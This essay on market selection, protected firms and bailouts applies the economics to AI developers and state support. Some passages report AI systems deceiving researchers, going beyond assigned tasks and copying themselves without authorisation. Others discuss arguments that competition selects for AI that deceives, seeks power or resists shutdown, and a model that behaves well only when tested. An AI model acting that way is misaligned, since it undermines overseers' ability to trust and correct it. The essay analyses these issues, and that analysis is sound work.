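Successful firms might simply employ more people who enter politics, and in 63% of cases a firm first became connected through someone who already worked there. Akcigit and colleagues therefore compared firms connected to politicians from parties that had narrowly won a local election with firms connected to politicians from parties that had narrowly lost, since such close results are nearly random. Firms on the winning side then grew more, but their productivity did not. This is much stronger evidence that political power itself caused the growth.

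Relative to their office staff, the largest firms in each local market employed the most politicians and, among firms with patents, applied for the fewest patents. The low patenting may have little to do with politics, because large American firms also innovate less for their size. But the pattern suggests that leading a market depends on more than innovation. New firms also seem to adapt, since the share that started out politically connected was about 2.3 percentage points higher in markets where the share of connected incumbents was 10 points higher.

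Political connections can help efficient firms get past pointless red tape. Microeconomic Insights' *Connecting to power*, a summary of the research, estimates that this raises Italy's output by 1.2%, but that the connections also weaken competition and innovation, which reduces the present value of output by 3%. Both figures are rough calculations from a model. If they are right, cutting the red tape for everyone would be better than letting some firms avoid it.

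### When the protector fails

A firm that relies on a protector also shares the protector's risks. Faccio and colleagues cite research by Raymond Fisman showing that shares in companies linked to Indonesia's President Suharto fell on bad news about his health. The news didn't make the companies' factories any worse, but investors expected less help from him.

Suppose 5% of an industry's firms would normally fail each year. Out of 100 firms, about 40 would close over ten years, and new firms could gradually take over their workers and customers. If a government prevents every closure for ten years and then runs out of money, those 40 may close at once. Some better firms may close with them because they too had come to depend on cheap credit. China deliberately put its state firms through something similar in the late 1990s.

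Delay can therefore make selection harsher and less accurate when it comes. It also makes another rescue more likely, because a government that could tolerate 5 failures may be unwilling to accept 40.

Sometimes the protector has a protector of its own. Of the 51 rescues of connected firms, 37 were in countries that received loans from the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank, and 24 of those came within a year after a loan. After adjusting for other differences, Faccio and colleagues put the chance of rescue as follows:

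| | Connected firm | Unconnected firm |
|---|---|---|
| Country without a loan | 4.9% | 2.2% |
| Country with a loan | 18.8% | 9.2% |

Countries seek these loans in a crisis, when more firms need rescuing anyway, so the loans did not necessarily cause the extra bailouts. But the loans may have let governments protect favoured firms for longer than their own money would have allowed.

### The case for weaker selection

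Weaker selection for efficiency can also have a benefit, because selection acts on firms' current performance and some firms that are doing badly now would have done well later. Levinthal and Posen simulated this problem in *Myopia of Selection* (2007), building on Nelson and Winter's account of firms that search for better ways of working.

In each run of the simulation, 200 firms make 20 yes-or-no choices whose effects depend on one another, then try to improve by changing them. Different ways of searching lead to almost the same average performance in the end, but at different speeds. The correlation between performance in round 15 and performance in round 100 is 0.52 for firms that check each change before making it, 0.36 for firms that try changes blindly, and 0.27 for firms that check their changes but work on one half of the problem first. It is lowest for this last group because starting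 on the other half undoes much of what they have learned.

Under strict selection, which closed about 95% of firms over 100 rounds, 71% of the surviving blind searchers would not have been among the best firms if all had been allowed to continue. Under milder selection, which closed about half of the firms, the figure was about 40%. Levinthal and Posen conclude that milder selection makes fewer errors and might benefit society if a firm's knowledge disappears when it closes.

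The two error rates are not directly comparable, because keeping 10 of 200 firms at random would give an error rate of 95%, while keeping half at random would give about 50%. Strict selection therefore beat chance by more than mild selection did. The simulation better supports the narrower claim that while firms are still learning, their present performance is a poor guide to which ones to keep.

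Other models suggest that selection can be too strong or go on too long. In *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017), the average skill of surviving firms can rise and then fall as selection continues. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay on evolution, argues that when selection is noisy enough, a strategy that pays off slowly can survive long enough to overtake one that pays off quickly.

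Slack can give a firm this extra time by paying for experiments that a firm with thin margins would have to stop. Biologists likewise describe relaxed selection as a source of new variation. When an organism inherits two copies of a gene, one can do the original job while the other accumulates changes. Most spare copies become useless, but a few acquire new functions. Holm (2014) similarly suggests that abundant resources allow various "mutations" to exist in an economy.

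Variety is useful only if later selection keeps the good variants and drops the rest. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation (2024)* illustrates this with Mao's call in 1957 to "let a hundred flowers blossom". The state later punished many of the dissidents who responded. The initial variety did not last because the later selection was for obedience.

In Qian and Xu's model of research, likewise, the same set of ideas can be worth funding only if the failures end early. Soft budget constraints are therefore a poor way to pay for exploration. A fixed amount of slack works better, because a monopolist with a fixed research budget has to end one project before starting another, at least if it can't borrow more. Even then, managers may prefer not to experiment at all, as at the long-protected iron ore mines.

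### Selection inside and above the firm

The covariance in the Price equation can apply to entities other than firms. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* stresses that any use of it has to identify the entity on which selection acts. If a company moves a tenth of its inputs from a product line with an efficiency of 90 to one with 110, its average efficiency rises by 2 points. This gain is a change within the firm if the entities are firms, but selection if they are product lines.

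*Three Facets of Organizational Adaptation* (Levinthal and Marino) counts selection among routines and behaviours within a firm as one of the ways organisations adapt. This selection can continue when the firm is protected from failure. Compact cars in Germany gained or lost customers whether or not their makers were at risk of failing. General Motors lost its chief executive and dropped several brands during its rescue.

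A firm tends to reward the people and divisions that bring it resources. Italian firms paid their politician employees more than comparable colleagues, and paid those in higher office more still. If a subsidy depends on jobs in a minister's district, head office has a reason to keep a plant open there and close a better one elsewhere. Protection can therefore affect which managers and divisions a firm favors, as well as which firms survive.

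Funders can also fail. A bank that keeps renewing bad loans should eventually run short of capital, which limits how many weak firms it can support. This discipline disappears if the state supports the bank too, or if savers have nowhere else to put their money, as in China. The cost then falls on the state. States also compete, but there are only about 200 and they rarely disappear, so selection among states is a slow and very noisy substitute for selection among firms.

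## Dominant AI companies and the pressure of competition

According to many warnings about advanced AI, a company that holds back for the sake of safety will lose to one that doesn't, so the AI systems in wide use will be dangerous even if nobody wanted them to be. This is an argument about market selection, and it works only if a company that holds back loses something it can't do without. The largest AI developers have rich parent companies or patient investors, and some politicians worry that the government backs them too.

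### What the evolutionary arguments assume

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from biologists' conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some must spread faster than others. AI systems easily meet these conditions. They vary in their goals and abilities, developers build new ones by adapting old ones, and users adopt some more widely than others.

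Selection would then favour systems that are good at spreading, whether or not they are good for people. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent has more options, so it should do better on average, and other companies will copy it. Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems that deceive their users, gain power or make themselves hard to switch off. He calls these traits selfish because they help a system spread at others' expense, even if the system has no selfish intentions.

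Hendrycks acknowledges that the argument depends on strong competition. In a best case he considers highly improbable, one well-funded lab builds safe AI, sells it at a reasonable price so that others have little reason to develop their own, and dominates AI as Google dominates search. Safety then depends on the monopoly's staff resisting temptation. Monopolies can also end. Microsoft made its browser, Internet Explorer, hard to avoid, but users deserted it as it became slow and insecure. Still, Microsoft retired it only in 2022, 27 years after the first version, and AI could change a great deal in much less time.

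The conditions for natural selection can hold even when selection is very weak, as it is among ordinary firms. Hendrycks would answer that AI generations may take minutes, so small advantages add up quickly. But generations that short require systems that copy themselves without waiting for people. As long as a company has to train a model, release it and see whether customers choose it, a generation takes weeks or months.

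*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that AI systems become selfish. It argues that economies serve people fairly well partly because economies depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work instead, workers will no longer receive most of the income and will lose influence over what the economy produces. Companies that insist on strict human oversight will be at a disadvantage and will eventually lose their place to those that don't.

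"Eventually" could be a long time, since inefficient firms often survive for years. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on cautious companies closing. The iron ore mines changed their work rules when they faced closure, and companies under the same threat could hand decisions to AI. Market power would remove that pressure, but even a monopolist would like to save on wages. AI can work around the clock, and employers currently don't have to pay it a minimum wage or make social security contributions for it.

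Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, and argues that people would notice and organise against it, as they have with earlier technologies. This is a fair criticism of how smoothly the scenario unfolds. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. A company that succeeded would have much the same protection as the politically connected firms in Italy.

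In reply to Hendrycks, Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is more like the domestication of animals than evolution in the wild. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but breeders chose which dogs reproduced and made many breeds meek and obedient by getting rid of aggressive animals. Companies likewise decide which AI systems to develop and release, and they have reasons to weed out disobedient ones. Domestication does not guarantee safety, however, since people also breed dogs to fight.

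Boudry and Friederich don't think market competition has to undo this. Flying became safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and regulators enforced it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the resulting settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer. Boudry and Friederich accept that AI will be harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and engineers don't fully understand how it works.

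The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels think the comparison with animals is too reassuring. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research summarises their argument in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, breeders selected animals for traits that did not affect human control, but developers select AI for cognitive capacity, which may weaken that control. Boudry answers in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that chess computers have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control, and that developers retrain models that misbehave.

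Chess computers are a weak comparison because they can only play chess. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, make a stronger objection to the idea that retraining is enough. Developers can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. The paper also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. Everyone in this debate agrees that AI systems reproducing in the wild would be dangerous. Such systems might not need customers, so market selection among companies would do little to restrain them.

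For today's companies, the domestication argument depends on competition almost as much as Hendrycks's does. Pan Am's failures hurt it because passengers could switch airlines and nobody covered its losses. If an AI developer's customers can't leave and its backers will pay for any mistake, outsiders have little influence over which traits it selects for in its AI. Hendrycks and his critics mostly disagree about what competition rewards. Protecting a company from competition and losses weakens both the pressure to cut corners and the pressure to be trustworthy.

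### Protection cuts both ways

Suppose two AI developers have 1,000 customers each. One has market power and earns 30 a year from each customer. The other has close rivals and earns 5. Each is considering a safety measure that costs 10,000 and protects only outsiders, such as testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Each product also has a fault that annoys customers and would cost 1,000 to fix.

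| | Protected developer | Exposed developer |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly profit | 30,000 | 5,000 |
| Profit after paying for the safety measure | 20,000 | −5,000 |
| Customers who leave if the fault remains | 2% | 40% |
| Profit lost if the fault remains | 600 | 2,000 |
| Does the repair pay for itself? | No | Yes |

Competition gives a developer a financial reason to repair the fault, but it also leaves the developer unable to afford the safety measure for outsiders unless its rivals have to pay for one too. A developer protected from competition can afford to protect outsiders, but nothing forces it to, and it has no financial reason to repair the fault. The effect of competition therefore depends largely on who is harmed when something goes wrong.

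According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), many of AI's harms affect third parties, such as the victims of fake intimate images, and companies have less reason to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The report also warns that a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar distinction. It predicts that fierce competition will encourage considerable spending to prevent many types of accident, because safety is hard to separate from product quality. But it argues that the leading developers neglect research into catastrophes that have not happened yet.

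Competitive pressure may also depend on a developer's place in the supply chain. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, which build products on it. Competition generally leads those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. The supplier may invest too little, because it doesn't receive the full benefit of making its model safer. If this analysis is right, competition may put the least pressure on the companies that build the most powerful systems.

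### Rivals, prices and switching

By several measures, the leading AI developers face strong competition. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October 2026, when only selected users had access. Three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places, and Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, was third. Artificial Analysis reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026) that Neon matched Fable 5.2 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task.

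Models turn over rapidly in the rankings, but the same three companies keep trading places. The rankings also measure performance, while the replicator equation describes market share. A programmer can often switch to a better model in minutes, but an office worker may have to use whichever assistant comes with the employer's software. If most customers are like the office worker, a company can fall behind several times without losing much business.

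Cheap rivals limit what the leaders can charge for ordinary work. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying its developer for each use, and the best ones are Chinese. Their users include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, November 2026). For security reasons, the Republican chairs of two House committees want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A ban would also indirectly support American developers by shielding them from competition.

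Building one of the most capable models is so expensive that few companies can try, and some that tried have given up. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had raised over $1 billion. Google made a similar deal with Character.AI, and Amazon made one with Adept. Weak developers can therefore disappear, but larger ones have often hired their staff, which leaves fewer independent rivals.

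Prices can be low even when selection isn't working, as Chinese manufacturing shows. An AI developer whose investors cover its losses can sell below cost, and an efficient rival without rich backers may close first.

### Who covers the losses

In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company expected to reach over $20 billion in annual revenue by the end of the year and had spending commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Those commitments averaged $175 billion a year, nearly nine times the revenue, and OpenAI was already making large losses. It could meet them only if its revenue grew enormously or others kept funding it.

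Large losses do not necessarily mean that a company has a soft budget constraint. A drug company also spends money for years before it has anything to sell. Suppose investors have put 60 into an AI developer that now needs another 40, and they would recover 5 by closing it. What they should do depends on how much they expect the finished company to be worth:

| Expected value of the company | 150 | 50 | 30 |
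|---|---|---|---|
| Profit or loss on the full 100 | 50 | −50 | −70 |
| Gain or loss from adding the last 40 | 110 | 10 | −10 |
| Share a new investor would need for the 40 | 27% | 80% | Over 100% |

Suppose a company with early losses needs a final investment of 40, and closing it now would return 5 to its investors. If the company will be worth 150, the early losses were part of a profitable plan. If it will be worth 50, investors would have done better never to start, but investing the final 40 now gains them 10, while closing gains them only 5. This is the refinancing problem behind soft budget constraints. If the company will be worth 30, the investors should close it, because continuing would lose them another 10.

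Investors may keep funding a loss-making company because they expect a profit or because they want to save money they have already put in, and an outsider sees the same thing in both cases. The terms of the funding may show the difference. New investors have no earlier investment to save, so if they pay high prices for small stakes, they probably expect a profit. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024 and $500 billion a year later. That looks much more like patience than an attempt to save sunk money, though it doesn't show that the investors are right.

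Deals with suppliers are harder to interpret, because a supplier can keep a developer going when no ordinary investor would. Suppose the company will be worth only 30, but its chip supplier offers the 40 in return for all the shares. The supplier loses 10 on the investment. But if the company spends 30 of the money on chips that cost the supplier 10 to make, the supplier earns 20 on the sale and comes out 10 ahead. That is enough to pay the old investors the 5 they would get from closing the company. This works only if the supplier couldn't have sold the chips to someone else at the same price.

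In September 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed data centres that used Nvidia's chips. A month later its rival AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for a cent each if OpenAI bought enough of its chips and AMD met other targets. Both suppliers stood to gain sales, so their backing is weaker evidence of OpenAI's prospects than an ordinary investor's would be, although they may simply have expected OpenAI to succeed.

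Debt should harden a company's budget constraint, because lenders can force the company into bankruptcy if it misses a payment. Much of AI companies' debt finances data centres, sometimes through separate companies. In October 2025, for example, Meta arranged about $27 billion for a site in Louisiana through a joint venture in which funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl own 80%. But debt also spreads the risk to lenders, and a government may find it harder to refuse a bailout to them than to an AI developer.

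Google, Meta and Microsoft can fund AI with money from their other businesses, so their AI divisions need to persuade only head office, rather than outside investors, to keep funding them. Head office can tolerate large losses for years. Meta continued to fund its virtual-reality division even though it made operating losses of more than $60 billion from 2020 to 2024. Some of Google's money for AI may come from monopoly profits, since an American court ruled in 2024 that the company had illegally maintained a monopoly in search.

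This cross-subsidy could give a careful division time to test its models, but it could also let a parent company sell AI below cost until independent developers run out of money. AI could replace search and office software, so the parent may have a sound business reason to fund it and own the replacement. Google's and Microsoft's published accounts do not separate AI clearly enough for outsiders to tell how much of the spending either company expects to earn back.

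### The debate over bailouts

On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a Wall Street Journal conference that the government might provide a "backstop" for the financing of AI infrastructure. She explained that a guarantee would make loans cheaper and let companies borrow more relative to their own money. Banks benefit from an expected rescue in the same way. Friar soon withdrew the word "backstop" and said that OpenAI was not seeking one from the government.

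Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman: "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers." Altman added that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees, but only for chip factories. In an October 2025 letter to the White House, however, OpenAI had asked the government to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, which would be public support, though not a bailout.

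David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, also ruled out a federal bailout. He said the United States had at least five major developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, and that if one failed, others would take its place. Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and in a January 2026 letter she pressed OpenAI on whether it would seek government help.

The economist Jason Furman, who advised President Obama, has argued that AI firms are unlike banks. A failed bank can interrupt its customers' payments and start a run on other banks within days. If an AI developer went bankrupt, its models and data centres would still exist, and a court could keep them running while creditors looked for a buyer. Customers who had built products on its models would have trouble, but many could switch to a competitor.

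In October 2026, House Democrats Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a nonbinding resolution opposing federal bailouts of AI companies and of financial institutions that become insolvent because they invested in AI (Luckey, 2026, *Democrats Push to Prevent Taxpayer Bailouts for AI Companies*). Failing businesses would go through bankruptcy instead.

Senator Adam Schiff (2026) wrote on 19 November that "no AI company is too big to fail" and called on Congress to rule out a taxpayer-funded bailout. Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026) relays a report that he would be the first senator to propose a resolution against AI bailouts. The report also says that Democrats expect attacks on AI companies' precarious finances to appeal to voters.

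Whether lenders should believe these promises depends on what fails. If one developer collapsed because its models were poor, Sacks's argument would be strong. Competitors could serve its customers and buy its data centres, so the government would have little reason to break its promise.

But developers could also fail together if customers were unwilling to pay enough to cover the cost of so many data centres. Companies with the same problem could not take a failed one's place. Schiff (2026), in *AI Isn’t Too Big to Fail*, says investors put $1 trillion into AI in the past year and warns of a possible financial crisis if companies can't pay them back. That risk is a good reason for a government to promise now that there will be no rescue, but a crisis is also when it would find the promise hardest to keep.

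Casar and Waters were right to include financial institutions, since a government could let an AI developer fail and still repay its lenders. Requiring bankruptcy is a limited safeguard because a government can finance the bankruptcy, as the US government did for General Motors. A nonbinding resolution also can't change what Congress would prefer to do in a crisis.

Promises not to rescue AI companies may still have some effect. If voters dislike these companies, a politician who backs a rescue will lose votes at the next election, which makes the promises more credible. But the same politician could support a developer less visibly, through tax relief or government contracts.

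A promise to let one developer fail therefore seems fairly believable, but a promise to let the whole industry and its lenders fail does not. If investors agree, competition between developers can still work, since badly run developers risk losing everything. But investors have less reason to worry about a mistake that every developer makes at once, so they may prefer a developer that builds as many data centres as its rivals to one that builds fewer in case demand falls short.

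### OpenAI's shelved model

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the company did so because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks.

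OpenAI's decision not to release this model suggests that competition does not force developers to release whatever they have. One explanation is that OpenAI had slack. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the cancellation, so it had new products to sell, and investors were used to covering its losses. A start-up with one product and three months of cash might have released the model.

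But customers would also have noticed the faults. Gangwar writes that GPT-6.1 Astra promised a major improvement in working without human assistance. A business that gives such a model access to its email and accounts needs the model to stay within its instructions. One bad incident could drive away customers and bring lawsuits or new regulation. On this explanation, OpenAI was responding to outside pressure, much as Boudry and Friederich would expect, and would have needed no slack to do so.

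The delay may have hurt OpenAI, since Google took first place in Artificial Analysis's ranking in late October, when OpenAI had expected to have its new model out. But OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and was back in the top two by the middle of the month. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI (November 2026) says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases. A company that can return to the top within weeks is under less pressure to take risks than the argument about a race implies, at least if its customers wait for it.

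The public record doesn't show which explanation mattered more, and both may be true. It would be more revealing if a developer held back a model that customers wanted and that endangered only outsiders, because customer pressure couldn't explain that decision, although fear of regulation might.

Both explanations also assume that the company knows what it has built. Hendrycks compares safety tests to the emissions tests that Volkswagen's cars passed because their software changed how the engine ran during them. OpenAI caught a model that misbehaved during testing. A model that behaved well only during the tests would have passed, and OpenAI would have had no reason to hold it back.

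## State-backed AI projects and competition between states

A government can keep an AI project going after customers and private investors have given up on it. The main forms of support, from the weakest protection to the strongest, are roughly these:

| Form of support | If the project does badly |
|---|---|
| Government contracts | The government can buy from a competitor |
| Cheap electricity or computing | Costs stay low, but the project still needs customers or investors |
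| Loans | The government may lend more in the hope of recovering its money |
| Shares | The government shares the loss and can add money without asking for repayment |
| Public project | The project continues for as long as the government pays |

The order is approximate, because a huge contract can protect a company better than a small loan.

In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full amount is about 1% of the annual revenue OpenAI expected to reach that year, too little to keep a large developer in business. Having four suppliers also lets the department compare them. But governments can drop a supplier for reasons unrelated to its product. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to lift its limits on mass domestic surveillance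 and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the government in court.

The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists other American support, including tax credits for data centres, help with export sales and a $1 billion loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which is to power Microsoft's data centres. Its claim that the government has already started bailing out the industry seems too strong, because the institute defines a bailout as support that prevents a collapse, and Microsoft was nowhere near collapse. These measures mostly make data centres cheaper to build and run, but they could make a later rescue more likely, since more companies and lenders would lose money if demand for AI fell short.

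Fully public AI projects exist, but they are small. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model they had trained on a public supercomputer. Its future depends on research budgets rather than paying customers. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* that Trump has ruled out nationalising the leading American developers.

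### The American stake in Intel

The US government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025, Intel announced that the government had agreed to buy 433.3 million shares, or 9.9% of the company, for $8.9 billion. The money came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received.

*'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026) describes court documents from a shareholder's lawsuit over the deal. According to Intel's notes, a Commerce Department lawyer warned the company not to treat the offer as a negotiation and urged it to consider how useful the administration's support could be, for instance in winning customers. Minutes of the board's discussion describe the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. If government backing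 brings Intel customers, the company could gain market share without making better chips, like the Italian firms that employed politicians.

Support does less damage to market selection when several competitors receive it and officials measure the results and can end it. The Intel deal falls short on all three. Intel was the only recipient. It still has to make secure chips for the military, but the government cancelled the claw-back and profit-sharing terms on an earlier $2.2 billion grant, so Intel can keep that money.

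Selling the government's stake in Intel would also have little effect. Trump has suggested that the government could sell its shares slowly (Malay Mail, 2026), but if other investors bought them, Intel would keep the $8.9 billion in government support.

The deal may weaken selection inside Intel too. Intel's foundry business, which makes chips for Intel and other companies, had an operating loss of about $13 billion in 2024. If Intel's stake in the business falls below 51% within five years, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. At the early November 2026 price of $56.28, that right would be worth roughly $8 billion to the government, mostly at the expense of other shareholders. These terms make it costly for Intel to give up a weak division, though there may be good security reasons for it to keep the factories.

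Some other American deals look better on these tests. The Council on Foreign Relations counts 30 deals involving ownership since January 2025, worth $26.7 billion, and notes that several have targets for 2028, such as testing a prototype of chip-making technology from the start-up xLight. In May 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to give IBM, GlobalFoundries and seven other companies about $2 billion for quantum computing in return for shares (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Funding nine companies leaves more room for competition than funding one. But outsiders may find it hard to follow the results, because stakes in private companies don't appear in public securities filings (Fortune, 2026).

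The legal basis for the stakes is uncertain. Fortune (2026) reports that other stakes taken under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that funds chip manufacturing, would also be in doubt if courts decide that the law did not authorise the Intel deal. A judge will hear the shareholder's case on 10 December 2026.

### Proposals for stakes in AI developers

In June 2026 a reporter asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in AI companies. According to Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), he described "concepts where pieces could be given to the American public" and said he had spoken with all the big companies. OpenAI had already proposed a public wealth fund that could pay returns to households.

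A month later, news outlets reported that OpenAI might give the government 5% of its shares (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). The shares would be worth about $42.5 billion, based on the $850 billion valuation in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). Sam Altman's idea was for other leading AI companies to give 5% as well, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

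Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would transfer half the ownership of the largest American AI companies to a public fund. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, says the fund would hold about $7 trillion and initially pay everyone in the country $1,000 a year. An independent commission could block company decisions that hurt the public.

These plans are much less advanced than the Intel deal:

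| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| 9.9% of Intel | Agreed in August 2025, now facing a lawsuit |
| Shares in nine companies for quantum computing grants | Agreed in May 2026 |
| 5% of OpenAI | Reported offer, July 2026 |
| Half of the largest AI companies | Bill introduced in June 2026 |
| Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | "I might", Trump said in a September 2026 interview |

If only OpenAI gave the US government a 5% stake, the officials who award contracts and write rules would have a financial reason to favour it over its competitors. If every leading developer gave up 5%, the government would have a similar interest in each. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, also raises the question of regulatory conflicts.

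### Would a stake make a rescue more likely?

A government that owns shares in a company has a reason to want it to survive. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) calculates that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, and concludes that the government would have a financial incentive to help AI companies grow.

But a small stake adds little to the financial case for a rescue. Suppose a failing AI company needs 10 from the government and would be worth 8 afterwards, so no private investor will provide the money. Without a rescue, its shares would be worthless. Officials assign a value of 6.5 to the jobs and security that a rescue would save.

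| Government's existing stake | Benefit if the 10 is a gift | Benefit if the government gets the whole company in return |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 14.5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 14.5 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 14.5 |
| 50% | 10.5 | 14.5 |

If the money is a gift, the rescue is worth its cost only when the government already owns at least about 44% of the company. If the government takes over the company in return, the rescue is worthwhile regardless of the government's earlier stake. The US government didn't need an existing stake in General Motors to rescue it.

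Politics may give the US government a stronger reason than money to keep Intel from failing. Trump has presented the government's stake in Intel as a personal success and told reporters in June that he should be a stockbroker, so letting the company fail would embarrass him. The stake fell from about $61 billion in June to about $24 billion in early November (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*), but it is still worth well over twice what the government paid.

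Paying dividends to the public would also give voters a reason to support rescuing AI companies. Trump said people would like AI better if they shared in its success. Many of his own supporters had turned against AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Their hostility makes promises not to rescue the companies more believable, but a yearly cheque could reduce that hostility.

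However, a passive stake can give taxpayers a share of the profits from support they were going to provide anyway. The US government has no seat on Intel's board, has agreed to vote with the board in most cases and has not promised more money. It can also sell its stake, as the Treasury did when it sold its last General Motors shares in December 2013, four and a half years after the company's bankruptcy, and accepted a loss.

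A government stake of 5% or 10% therefore probably makes a rescue only slightly more likely, mostly by tying politicians' reputations to the company. Public ownership of half the industry would have a larger effect, because the government would bear half of any fall in the industry's value.

### China's developers and chipmakers

China spreads its support for AI developers widely. A national AI fund worth 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) started in January 2025. Cities also invest, and Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu have all put money into the developer Zhipu. Its rivals include Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which grew out of a private hedge fund. Chinese developers let anyone download many of their models, so foreign companies can test them and choose among them. This resembles South Korea's use of exports to judge the firms it supported, although a free download earns the developer nothing.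 The danger is that every city will want to keep its own developer, as Chinese provinces have done with car makers.

Huawei and a few other Chinese chipmakers have a protected market, because American export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China and the Chinese government has pressed companies to buy domestic ones. China's national chip fund raised another 344 billion yuan in 2024. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres that used Chinese chips.

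Suppose a domestic chip needs 40% more electricity than a foreign one for the same work. If a subsidy halves the price of electricity for data centres that use the domestic chip, their electricity bill is 30% lower than it would be with the foreign chip at full price, so their operators have less reason to demand a more efficient one.

DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. But the total supply is still small. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest.

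China sometimes lets chip projects fail. The Wuhan company HSMC planned to invest 128 billion yuan in a factory, but it ran out of money in 2020 and dismissed its staff in 2021 without producing chips commercially. Tsinghua Unigroup, a much larger chip group, went through bankruptcy after defaulting on its bonds, and state-backed investors took it over in 2022. Its memory-chip business survived. So the government may be willing to give up on a particular company while protecting the industry.

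### Europe's gigafactories

The European Union supports AI mainly through computing. It plans seven AI "gigafactories", or large computing centres, for about €30 billion, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). The plan relies on private investors as well as public money.

A shared computing centre can preserve selection among AI developers, because if one developer fails, others can use the machines. The centres themselves may be harder to close, because if there is only enough demand for five centres, each host government will want the closures to happen elsewhere.

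Europe's targets also measure spending better than they measure success. The EU's envoy for industrial AI has proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030, according to *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (EUbusiness, November 2026). Europe could reach that target even if its data centres were half-empty. The number of paying users would be a better test, if officials accounted for any discounts those users received.

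Here is how the main cases compare:

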